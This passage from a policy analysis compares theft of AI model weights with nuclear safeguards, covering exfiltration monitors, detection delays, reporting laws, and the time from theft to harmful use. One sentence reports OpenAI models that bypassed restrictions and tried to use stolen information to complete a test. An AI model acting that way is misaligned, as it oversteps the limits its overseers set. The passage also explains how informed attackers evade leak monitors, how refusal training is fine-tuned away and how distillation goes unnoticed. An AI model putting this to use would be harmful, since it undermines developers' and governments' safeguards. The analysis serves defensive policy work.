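This caps how much data can leave unnoticed, but it does not give a probability of catching the thief. It gives the developer 200 days to find the thief using other defences. The cap holds only if nobody interferes with the checking server or its records, and attackers cannot predict which answers the server will check. The method does not cover physical theft or signals hidden in something other than the text, such as the timing of answers.

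The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives a figure below 1% and a later passage gives 0.01%. The check applies to individual tokens, so at 1% almost every 500-token answer would contain at least one false alarm, compared with about one in 20 at 0.01%. At either rate, a large service would produce too many alarms for people to investigate, so it needs a rule for combining them.

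### A monitor that accumulates evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) supplies such a rule. Its monitor also replays answers on a trusted server, but it checks each answer as a whole. It looks for mismatches that rounding errors are unlikely to explain, using seven thresholds for "unlikely". Before monitoring starts, the researchers measure how often normal answers cross each threshold.

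The monitor keeps a score for each threshold, starting at 1, and multiplies it after every answer by

factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often normal answers cross it, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a crossing multiplies the score by 5.5, while an answer without one halves it. At most one in ten normal answers crosses the threshold, so the factor averages no more than 1 and the score does not tend to rise. A server that leaks data crosses the threshold more often, and its score can grow quickly. Four crossings in a row would take it from 1 to 915.

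The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Normal traffic has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever pushing the average that high, according to Ville's inequality, a mathematical result from 1939. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring normal behaviour. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This is a stricter guarantee than the 5% false-alarm rate suggested for nuclear accounts. An inspector who accepted a 5% risk at each yearly stocktaking would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years. But the 1% limit holds only while the traffic resembles the answers used to set up the monitor. The developer may have to measure normal behaviour again when the model, the server software or the mix of customers changes, and at leading developers all of these change often.

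Detection depended heavily on how much the attacker knew. The researchers tested four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each case by resampling a smaller set. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every attack stream, with a median delay of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on normal streams.

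Attackers were much harder to catch if they knew the seed. At the highest leak rate tested, the monitor caught every stream from two models. It caught 1.7% of streams from a third within the 250 answers, and none from the fourth. But these leaks are slow. The fourth model leaked about 0.03 bits per token. If a service sent out 1 TB of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, moving a 1 TB model at that rate would take nearly three years. A password or an encryption key could still get out almost at once, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn about small secrets in general.

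They also turned the token check from the 2025 study into an alarm that sounded at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm sounded on every normal stream and missed every attack by the less informed attacker. This shows that a limit on leakage does not yet provide a usable alarm, but it does not disprove the earlier cap on hidden data, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the warnings.

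An AI version of the IAEA's detection target could use a leak rate instead of an amount of material, for example a 95% chance of detecting any leak fast enough to copy out the full model within 90 days. Results like these make such a target testable for one route out of the network. But they come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and researchers would need to repeat them on a working commercial service before a regulator could rely on them.

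### How long thefts have gone unnoticed

The assumed 5% chance of detection per day is fairly realistic as an average. It implies that a company notices half of all intrusions within about two weeks. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024, down from 205 days a decade earlier. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when an outsider reported it. The overall figure includes extortion cases, in which the attackers reveal themselves to the victim, so it probably understates how long a thief trying to stay hidden can go unnoticed.

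Detection after 11 days is soon enough only if data leaves slowly. If a thief began copying a 1 TB model as soon as he got in, limiting outgoing data to about 8 Mbit/s would make the transfer last 11 days, and half of these thefts would still finish unnoticed. Intruders usually need time to find the weights and get access to them, which gives the defender some extra days.

Detection can also take longer than the average when nobody is looking in the right place. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. According to the indictment, he had copied more than 500 files by May 2023. Google questioned him that December about some later uploads, and he said he had no other files. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself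 to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

More than 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and its discovery. If Google had had an independent 5% chance of noticing each day, the probability of such a long delay would have been less than one in a trillion. A monitoring system that misses a method on the first day may well miss it on the hundredth, so a long transfer helps defenders only if they can recognise it. Ding took documents, which are much smaller than a model, so a bandwidth limit designed for terabytes would hardly have slowed him.

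There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that none took place, because a successful thief has little reason to announce it. RAND counts one leak of a leading model before then, and arguably two. Weights that Meta had shared with researchers appeared online in 2023, and those of a model from the French company Mistral appeared in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks became known because somebody published the files.

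In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The case involved access to models but not the theft of weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. A faster response would have made little difference, because nearly all of the delay was in noticing the problem.

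### When the law requires a report

The laws that cover leading developers set deadlines for reporting incidents, and some of them look much stricter than the IAEA's one-month goal.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | When the developer becomes aware of it |
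| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

None of these reporting deadlines is counted from the theft itself. A developer that took 11 days to notice an intruder and then used all five days allowed under the EU code would report 16 days after the break-in. If it took 19 months to notice, it could report 19 months and five days after the first theft and still meet the deadline. The IAEA's timeliness goal is counted from the diversion, so poor monitoring makes it harder to meet. A reporting deadline gives developers no such reason to monitor well, because they don't have to report thefts they haven't noticed.

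The rules also differ in what they count as an incident. The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily, counts the theft of weights itself, whereas California counts a theft only if it causes death or injury. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That would close the gap in California's wording, but it would not make anyone notice a theft sooner.

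A regulator that wanted a deadline that starts at the theft could require developers to stage thefts. RAND's tests for SL4 already include attempts to exfiltrate weights. Without warning the security staff, a test team could try to move a dummy file as large as the real model and record how long the staff took to notice and stop it. If the staff stopped 29 attempts out of 29, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would stop at least 90% of similar attempts. The result would apply only to the kinds of theft the team tried.

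## How long from stolen weights to harmful use, and what can be done meanwhile

The IAEA's conversion times range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI, the conversion time would be the time between a thief getting the complete weights and using them to do harm. No official estimate appears to exist. Researchers have measured some of the steps, mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones, and the rest has to be estimated with arithmetic and guesswork.

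The IAEA assumes that weapon makers have everything ready and have rehearsed. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a thief already has chips, software for running large models and trained staff. He can also rehearse most of the technical steps before the theft, because an open-weight model is a good substitute for the closed one he plans to steal. Even very large models may be available for this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and scheduled its open release for the same month.

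### Getting the model to run

Storage that reads 5 gigabytes a second can load a 1 TB file into the chips' memory in a little over three minutes, and a practised team should have the model running within hours.

A thief who has the weights but not the developer's software needs longer to start using the model. Public software can run most open-weight models, but a leading closed model may have an unusual design that only its developer's code supports. In that case, the thief's engineers have to reconstruct the code. There appear to be no published measurements of how long this takes. A few days to several weeks seems plausible for a skilled team, and less if one of them used to work for the developer.

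Developers could try to lengthen this step. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes software that disguises the layout of a model's weights in the memory of the chips that serve it. Someone who copied the memory would have to work out the right order before using the weights. The proposal covers inference because developers spread it over rented chips and shared data centres, which they control less than their training clusters. The disguise would not help against a thief who took the original file from storage.

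### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers protect closed models partly by running separate programs that screen customers' questions and the model's answers. These programs stay on the developer's servers when a thief takes the model file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

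The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but is easy to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it from 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They used nine kinds of attack, searched for the best settings for each, and kept only results in which the model's score on a broad exam fell by no more than a tenth. They then graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and plausibility. Every model reached more than 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, reached 0.86 to 0.93 in preliminary tests. One of the five defences lowered the worst score for harmful answers by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

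These attacks need little computing. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take 16 chips about 26 hours, and attacks that succeed against refusals generally use far less data. Training takes more memory than running a model, so the thief might need extra chips or a lighter form of fine-tuning. A reasonable estimate is that an attack would take between a few hours and two days.

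A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that might relate to biological threats from the training data, about 8 to 9% of the total under the stricter filter, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

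That is a large gain in steps, but the attack is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in chip time for an attacker who has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The paper's own test used models that predict the properties of proteins, with viral proteins left out of their training data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. The computing needed grew faster than model size, rising roughly 30 to 80 times for a 20-fold increase from 150 million to 3 billion weights.

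In *DETER* (late 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model, during its original training, to become worse at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. At about a billion weights, this model needed 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 100,000. That is 20 times as much, but still only about the length of 15 to 20 novels. The fine-tuning needed rose about fivefold as the models grew ninefold. If that trend continued up to a trillion weights, which is far from certain, a thief would need some 400 million tokens, or about four days on 16 chips.

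However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage over an unfiltered one in a short fine-tuning test could disappear with almost no effort. The runs were much shorter than the original ones, so they do not show how a long attack would go, but they cast doubt on treating 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

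The measurements are also hard to compare. A filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to catch up in one study and up to 305 million in another, because the studies used different models, subjects and tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, reports the most impressive figure. With 1.8 billion weights, a model trained this way learned medicine 7,000 times less efficiently. But that figure is for training on text with the medicine removed. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a similarly filtered model directly on medical text, it caught up after about 230,000 tokens.

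Developers who find a dangerous ability only after training have even fewer options. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested ways to delete a skill from a finished model, using Perl programming as a harmless example. No method was both precise and durable. In the five cleanest cases, the model regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples.

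The time needed to restore missing knowledge to a trillion-weight model depends on how the *Deep Ignorance* result scales and how many chips the thief has. The lower row of this table assumes that the stolen model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and that retraining takes the same share of the original token count as in that study.

| Text needed for retraining | Time on 16 chips | Time on 3,000 chips |
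|---|---|---|
| 305 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 3 days | 25 minutes |
| 8.3 billion tokens, the same share of the original training | 90 days | 12 hours |

A thief might struggle to find 8.3 billion tokens on a narrow subject, but may not need them. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt.

### From a working model to the harm

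The next step is to make the model better at the particular task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing this before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. They first reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, then trained it further on biology and hacking.

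The extra training had limited effect. In biology, the model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. Most of its gains came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser. In hacking, it hardly improved, and without hints it solved none of the exercises on simulated company networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded the model stayed below OpenAI's danger thresholds in both fields.

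Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor result in hacking to the model's extensive earlier training in general tasks. A stolen leading model would have had much more of this training, so a thief might gain little by adapting it and could skip that step. For a thief who did adapt it, a million dollars would buy about 250,000 chip-hours at $4 each, enough to run 3,000 chips for three and a half days or 16 chips for nearly two years. Experts would also have to assemble the training data, which could take months, but a well-prepared thief would do that before the theft.

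After that he has to carry out the plan, and how long this takes depends on his aim. A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites tests from early 2026 in which a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65. The best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, though no public model had yet finished the whole attack. An attack on a real network may take weeks of searching, but a thief with enough chips can search many networks at once.

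Most of a biological attack takes place away from a computer. The tests that OpenAI used divide an attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and a model can complete only ideation without somebody doing physical work. People have to obtain materials, learn laboratory skills and repeat failed experiments, which probably takes months and may take more than a year. Good advice can reduce the number of failures but not the time cultures take to grow.

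| Step | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Load and run the model | Hours | Arithmetic |
| Replace missing software | None to several weeks | Guess |
| Undo refusal training | Hours to two days | Tests on open-weight models |
| Restore missing knowledge | None to three months | Tests on small models, scaled up |
| Adapt the model to the task | None to nearly two years | One study's budget, divided by the number of chips |
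| Carry out a cyberattack | Hours to months | Simulated attacks and judgement |
| Carry out a biological attack | Months to more than a year | Judgement |

A thief who also stole the software could have an unrestricted model working within a day or two if the model needed no retraining. That is less time than the IAEA estimates for plutonium metal. A thief with 16 chips who had to restore missing knowledge and then spent the full budget on adapting the model would need more than two years, well beyond the IAEA's upper figure of one year for low-enriched uranium. Without the adaptation, he would need roughly three to five months, which is within the IAEA's range for that material.

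The comparison is inexact because the IAEA counts time only until the metal parts are finished. The nearest equivalent for AI is a working model. Ending the count there would make sense for cyberattacks, but it would leave out most of the time needed for a biological attack. The IAEA also assumes that the attacker has everything else ready. An inspectorate for AI cannot simply do the same, because a bomb maker with a finished workshop still needs plutonium, while a group that had already mastered all the laboratory work would hardly need the model.

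### Whether a graded table would make sense

The IAEA's conversion times are longer for oxide than for metal, and longer still for irradiated fuel, so it inspects spent fuel less often than separated plutonium. A regulator could likewise try setting different deadlines for models that are ready to run, those that need fine-tuning and those that need much retraining.

The first two groups would differ by a day or so, which is less than the uncertainty about missing software. The third group is a better idea, but its conversion could take from under half an hour to three months, depending mostly on the thief's chips. Money has much less effect on nuclear conversion times. Even the Manhattan Project, according to Cochran, let its first irradiated fuel cool for about 32 to 50 days before processing it.

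A model's place in the table would also be unreliable, because its tamper resistance is only as good as the best attack so far, and a newly published attack could change it. Inspectors can see whether plutonium is metal or spent fuel, and new research does not turn one into the other. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that independent testers break even the best within several hundred. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to judge a model by all the variants that others could make from it, and notes that current safeguards typically fail. Proud and Fram add that nothing done to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could always train a model from scratch.

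It would be safer to treat every complete, readable set of dangerous weights as ready to run. The best counterpart to spent fuel is an encrypted file whose key the thief does not have. Encryption delays the thief for as long as the key stays safe, and an inspector can check that the developer stores its weights encrypted. Deadlines could also vary with the type of harm feared. A model that is dangerous mainly because of its hacking skills would need a much shorter deadline than one that might help with a biological weapon.

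### What governments can still do after a theft

A government that finds diverted plutonium can seize it, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of a model that anyone can download. Even a thief who returned a stolen model could not prove that he had kept no copy. Any response to a theft therefore has to limit what the thief can do with the model.

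Cutting off a thief's computing power works best against harms that need thousands of copies of the model. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, but it first has to recognise the stolen model, and changing a single weight defeats a simple comparison of hashes. A thief with 16 chips of his own doesn't need a cloud account, and no one can quickly cut off a government that has large data centres. Export controls might slow that government's purchase of more chips over several years.

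Patching software is more promising because the developer still has the model too. The developer can use it, probably with far more chips, to look for the flaws that the thief could find with his copy, and tell the companies responsible. But a thief can use a flaw as soon as he finds it, while hospitals, factories and water companies may take months to install a repair, and some old equipment never gets one.

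Against a biological attack, governments can ask companies that make DNA to order to check sequences and customers more strictly. Many of these companies already do some screening. Because an attacker would need months of laboratory work, a warning would have time to reach them, but screening does not stop someone who gets material from nature or another laboratory. Stricter screening would be useful even if no weights had been stolen, so waiting for a theft would be a mistake. Wallace and colleagues call for investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats, because developers have few useful ways to intervene after they release a model's weights.

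All these measures depend on the developer telling somebody. LawAI, a legal research institute, examined a breach at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to use stolen information to complete a test. LawAI concluded that it was far from clear whether the breach met every condition for a mandatory report. Governments could also disagree about how widely to share a warning. Allies need it to protect their own networks, but other criminals would learn from a public announcement that a copy is in circulation and may be for sale.

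A government can name the thief even when the evidence comes from intelligence agencies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six firms based in China of copying abilities from American models on a large scale, through distillation and without taking weight files. Just Security argues that the American government has its own interest in keeping such abilities from China's military and intelligence services, but notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign gained. Accusations and sanctions don't remove a model that a firm has already trained. Courts are even slower. A jury convicted Linwei Ding more than three and a half years after he began copying Google's files. Punishment may deter the next thief, and deterrence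 is part of the IAEA's stated purpose, but it comes too late for the original theft.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A late warning may still be useful. Nuclear safeguards also leave little time for diplomacy, yet governments still want to know when plutonium disappears. A warning about a stolen model can reach thousands of organisations that can protect themselves even if nobody finds the thief. The defenders also have the original model and usually more chips than the thief. Prevention will sometimes fail, so somebody will need the warning. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that leading companies do not protect their most advanced internal models as well as those models' abilities require.

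The first argument for relying on prevention alone is that a thief can act before anyone detects the theft. If a developer notices after 11 days, the median for intrusions in general, a thief who had the model running on the second day has already used it for nine. Defenders also have to guess what he will do with it. Stolen plutonium is useful mainly for weapons, while a stolen model can help with hacking one week and fraud the next, so defenders might screen DNA orders when the thief never planned to make a biological weapon. Nor can they tell when the danger is over, because nobody can confirm that every copy has been recovered. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the loss of expensive intellectual property as much less serious than what follows once the weights are out.

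Both sides are partly right, because they have different harms in mind. For cyberattacks and other harms that stay inside computers, an alarm after the transfer ends will usually come too late to prevent the first attacks, though it may reduce later ones. For a biological plan that takes six months, an alarm on day 11 leaves more than five months for tighter screening and a police investigation. The end of the transfer should therefore remain the main deadline for detecting a theft. A second deadline of a week or two, for telling governments about any theft the guards missed, would also be worth having, since most useful responses take months and work better the earlier they start.

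## How fast a stolen model loses its advantage

Plutonium-239, the isotope weapon makers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a thief who hides 8 kg of it for ten years loses about 2 grams to decay and can still make a bomb from the rest. A model's weights do not decay, but the lead they give may last only months, because developers keep releasing better models. How much this reduces the harm of a theft depends on what the thief wants the model for.

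### Relative value and absolute capability

A model has relative value if its holder gains from having a better model than rivals have. A company with the best programming model can win customers, and an army with the best planning model may outthink an opponent. This value falls when a rival gets a better model, even though the file itself has not changed.

Absolute capability is what the model can help someone do. If a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2030, even if it has fallen far behind the leading models by then.

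A model's absolute capability matters less once defences improve. For example, a model that can break into a certain browser is less useful once everyone has installed the patch. Stealing a model also adds little once anyone can download one with the same capability. Guarding the original file then no longer helps, though the world is no safer. The IAEA has never had this problem, because plutonium is not freely available.

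### How fast the leading models improve

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the best available measure of how quickly relative value falls. It combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. The original version assumes that a model's score on a test depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

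Here *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula estimates abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

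Epoch AI found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5.

Progress may have sped up again since then. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, puts the record at 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders in November. The earlier trend predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so 174 is just inside the top of that range. A rise of 11.5 points in five months would be about 28 points a year, twice the earlier pace.

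Some of that jump may come from a change in the index. Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable. Index scores are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Hong tested both leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

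### How far behind the free models are

The capability lag is how long it takes, after a capability first appears in a leading model, for it to appear in models anyone can download. Researchers have measured it in several ways.

| Models compared with the leading closed ones | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
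| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Two open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Best open-weight model, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models that run on one gaming chip (Epoch AI) | Up to August 2025 | 6–12 months |

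The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI considered an open model caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Open models probably do worse on private tests because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones.

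The results for hacking are somewhat different. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute's 2025 tests had found larger gaps, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

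A single model can also be close to the best in one field and far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on the Chinese model Kimi K3 beating the best American models in a web programming ranking. But in July Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, between the records set in February and March, so it was four to five months behind.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British institute asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome (CAISI, 2026). The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, but that network had no active defenders.

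A model that needs only a gaming computer is available to far more people than one that needs a server. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The index suggests a longer lag more recently, of about 12 to 16 months. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which have just over 30 billion weights each and fit on such a chip when compressed, scored 142.4 and 145.0 in April 2026. Leading models had first passed those scores in December 2024 and April 2025.

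### What a warning can still protect

Suppose a thief steals a model on the day of its release, free models lag by L months, and the developer notices the theft after D months. At most

L − D

months of exclusive advantage remain for anyone to deny him. With a lag of four months and detection after 11 days, about 3.6 months remain. If detection takes three months, one month remains. If it takes 19 months, as it did with Linwei Ding's first uploads from Google, the thief has long since had the whole advantage. A developer that wanted to keep at least three quarters of a four-month lead within reach would have to notice a theft within a month, which happens to be the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium.

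This is an upper limit, since a warning only lets governments hinder the thief. If the stolen model has already been on sale for three months, those months must be subtracted too.

The calculation changes when the stolen model is one that its developer never released. Free models then have to close the gap to the public leaders and the gap between those and the secret model. If both keep improving at the same steady pace, the lag is

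L = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

The table starts from Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points between open and public closed models and adds different secret leads.

| Secret model's lead over the best public one | L at 14 points a year | L at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 3 months |
| 7 points | 13 months | 6 months |
| 14 points | 19 months | 9 months |

A secret lead of 7 points would nearly double how long the theft matters. The true figure could be higher, because rivals cannot study or query a model they cannot access.

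Outsiders do not know how large these leads are, but there are signs that they are substantial. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Earlier that month, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) described how a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. An inspectorate that looked only at products on sale would miss the unreleased model files, which would stay useful to a thief the longest.

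A stolen model file may be able to do more than the public product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. A thief would therefore gain hacking and biology capabilities that Fable's users cannot get, and would keep that advantage until free models caught up in those two fields.

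### How a thief can keep a model up to date

The estimate of L assumes that the stolen model does not change, but a capable thief can keep training it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how much this can achieve when it spent a year building on its own DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Epoch AI scores the original at 133.1 and its descendant DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at 146.5. The model gained 13 points in a year when the leading models gained 12.

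Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original V3 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ in total for V3.2, so the year's improvements took about a quarter more compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, the extra 0.9 × 10²⁴ would take nine days on 3,000 chips and four and a half years on 16. These figures leave out failed experiments, which can use more compute than the final run.

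DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in the world, and few thieves could match them, though a state might. With enough chips and staff, a state could keep a stolen model level with the frontier for a year or more, so the four-month lag greatly understates how long the state would benefit from the theft. A criminal group with 16 chips would fall behind about as fast as the index suggests.

Even without further training, an old model can improve when someone connects it to better software tools or gives it more computing time per question. The file also shows how the developer arranged the model's layers, which may save a rival some experiments. Perhaps most usefully, the thief can use the stolen model to write training material for his own, with no limit on the number of questions and no one monitoring its use.

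### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a developer improve a model without stealing another. For example, in Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from September 2024, scored 47% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek published a version of it trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, and that version scored 62%.

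A model trained on another model's answers may not need many of them. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a model of the same size, s1-32B, on only 1,000 worked examples produced by a Google model, and it reached almost 60%. So few examples can hardly have taught it much new science. They mostly taught it to reason at length, which uses more computing power per question.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models against its terms of use. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. A company that distils can therefore switch to each new model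 as it is released, which a thief who has only a copy of an older model cannot do.

Such campaigns are hard to spot because each account makes few exchanges, in this case an average of only about 670. If an answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the whole campaign would have taken 16 billion tokens, about 6% of the daily output of a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. A limit on outgoing data would not have slowed the campaign, and every answer would have passed a check that it came from the right model.

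These are one company's figures about its competitors, and they do not show how much the three companies gained. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder thinks that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. The link may be that Anthropic's safeguards block most dangerous questions about hacking, so a model that learned from the public version would pick up its general skills but few of its offensive hacking skills. That would fit Kimi K3's scores, but the scores could also mean that Moonshot simply did not train the model much for hacking.

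If the explanation is right, refusals protect against distillation better than against theft. A thief can remove them from the stolen weights within hours or days, while a paying customer has to get past them on the developer's servers.

### Why compute thresholds age

Laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models assume that a given capability takes a given amount of compute, but that amount keeps shrinking. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of better algorithms and chips. The access effect is that more people can reach a capability that once only the richest developers could afford. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the same budget. The biggest spenders usually stay ahead and meet new dangers first, but others reach the same point later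 on much smaller budgets.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ after a little over two years.

| Earlier closed model | Later open-weight model | ECI scores | Compute used by the later model | Time between them |
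|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 126 and 133 | One sixth | 21 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 142 and 142 | One eighth | 3 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 147 and 148 | About one eighty-fifth | 6–7 months |

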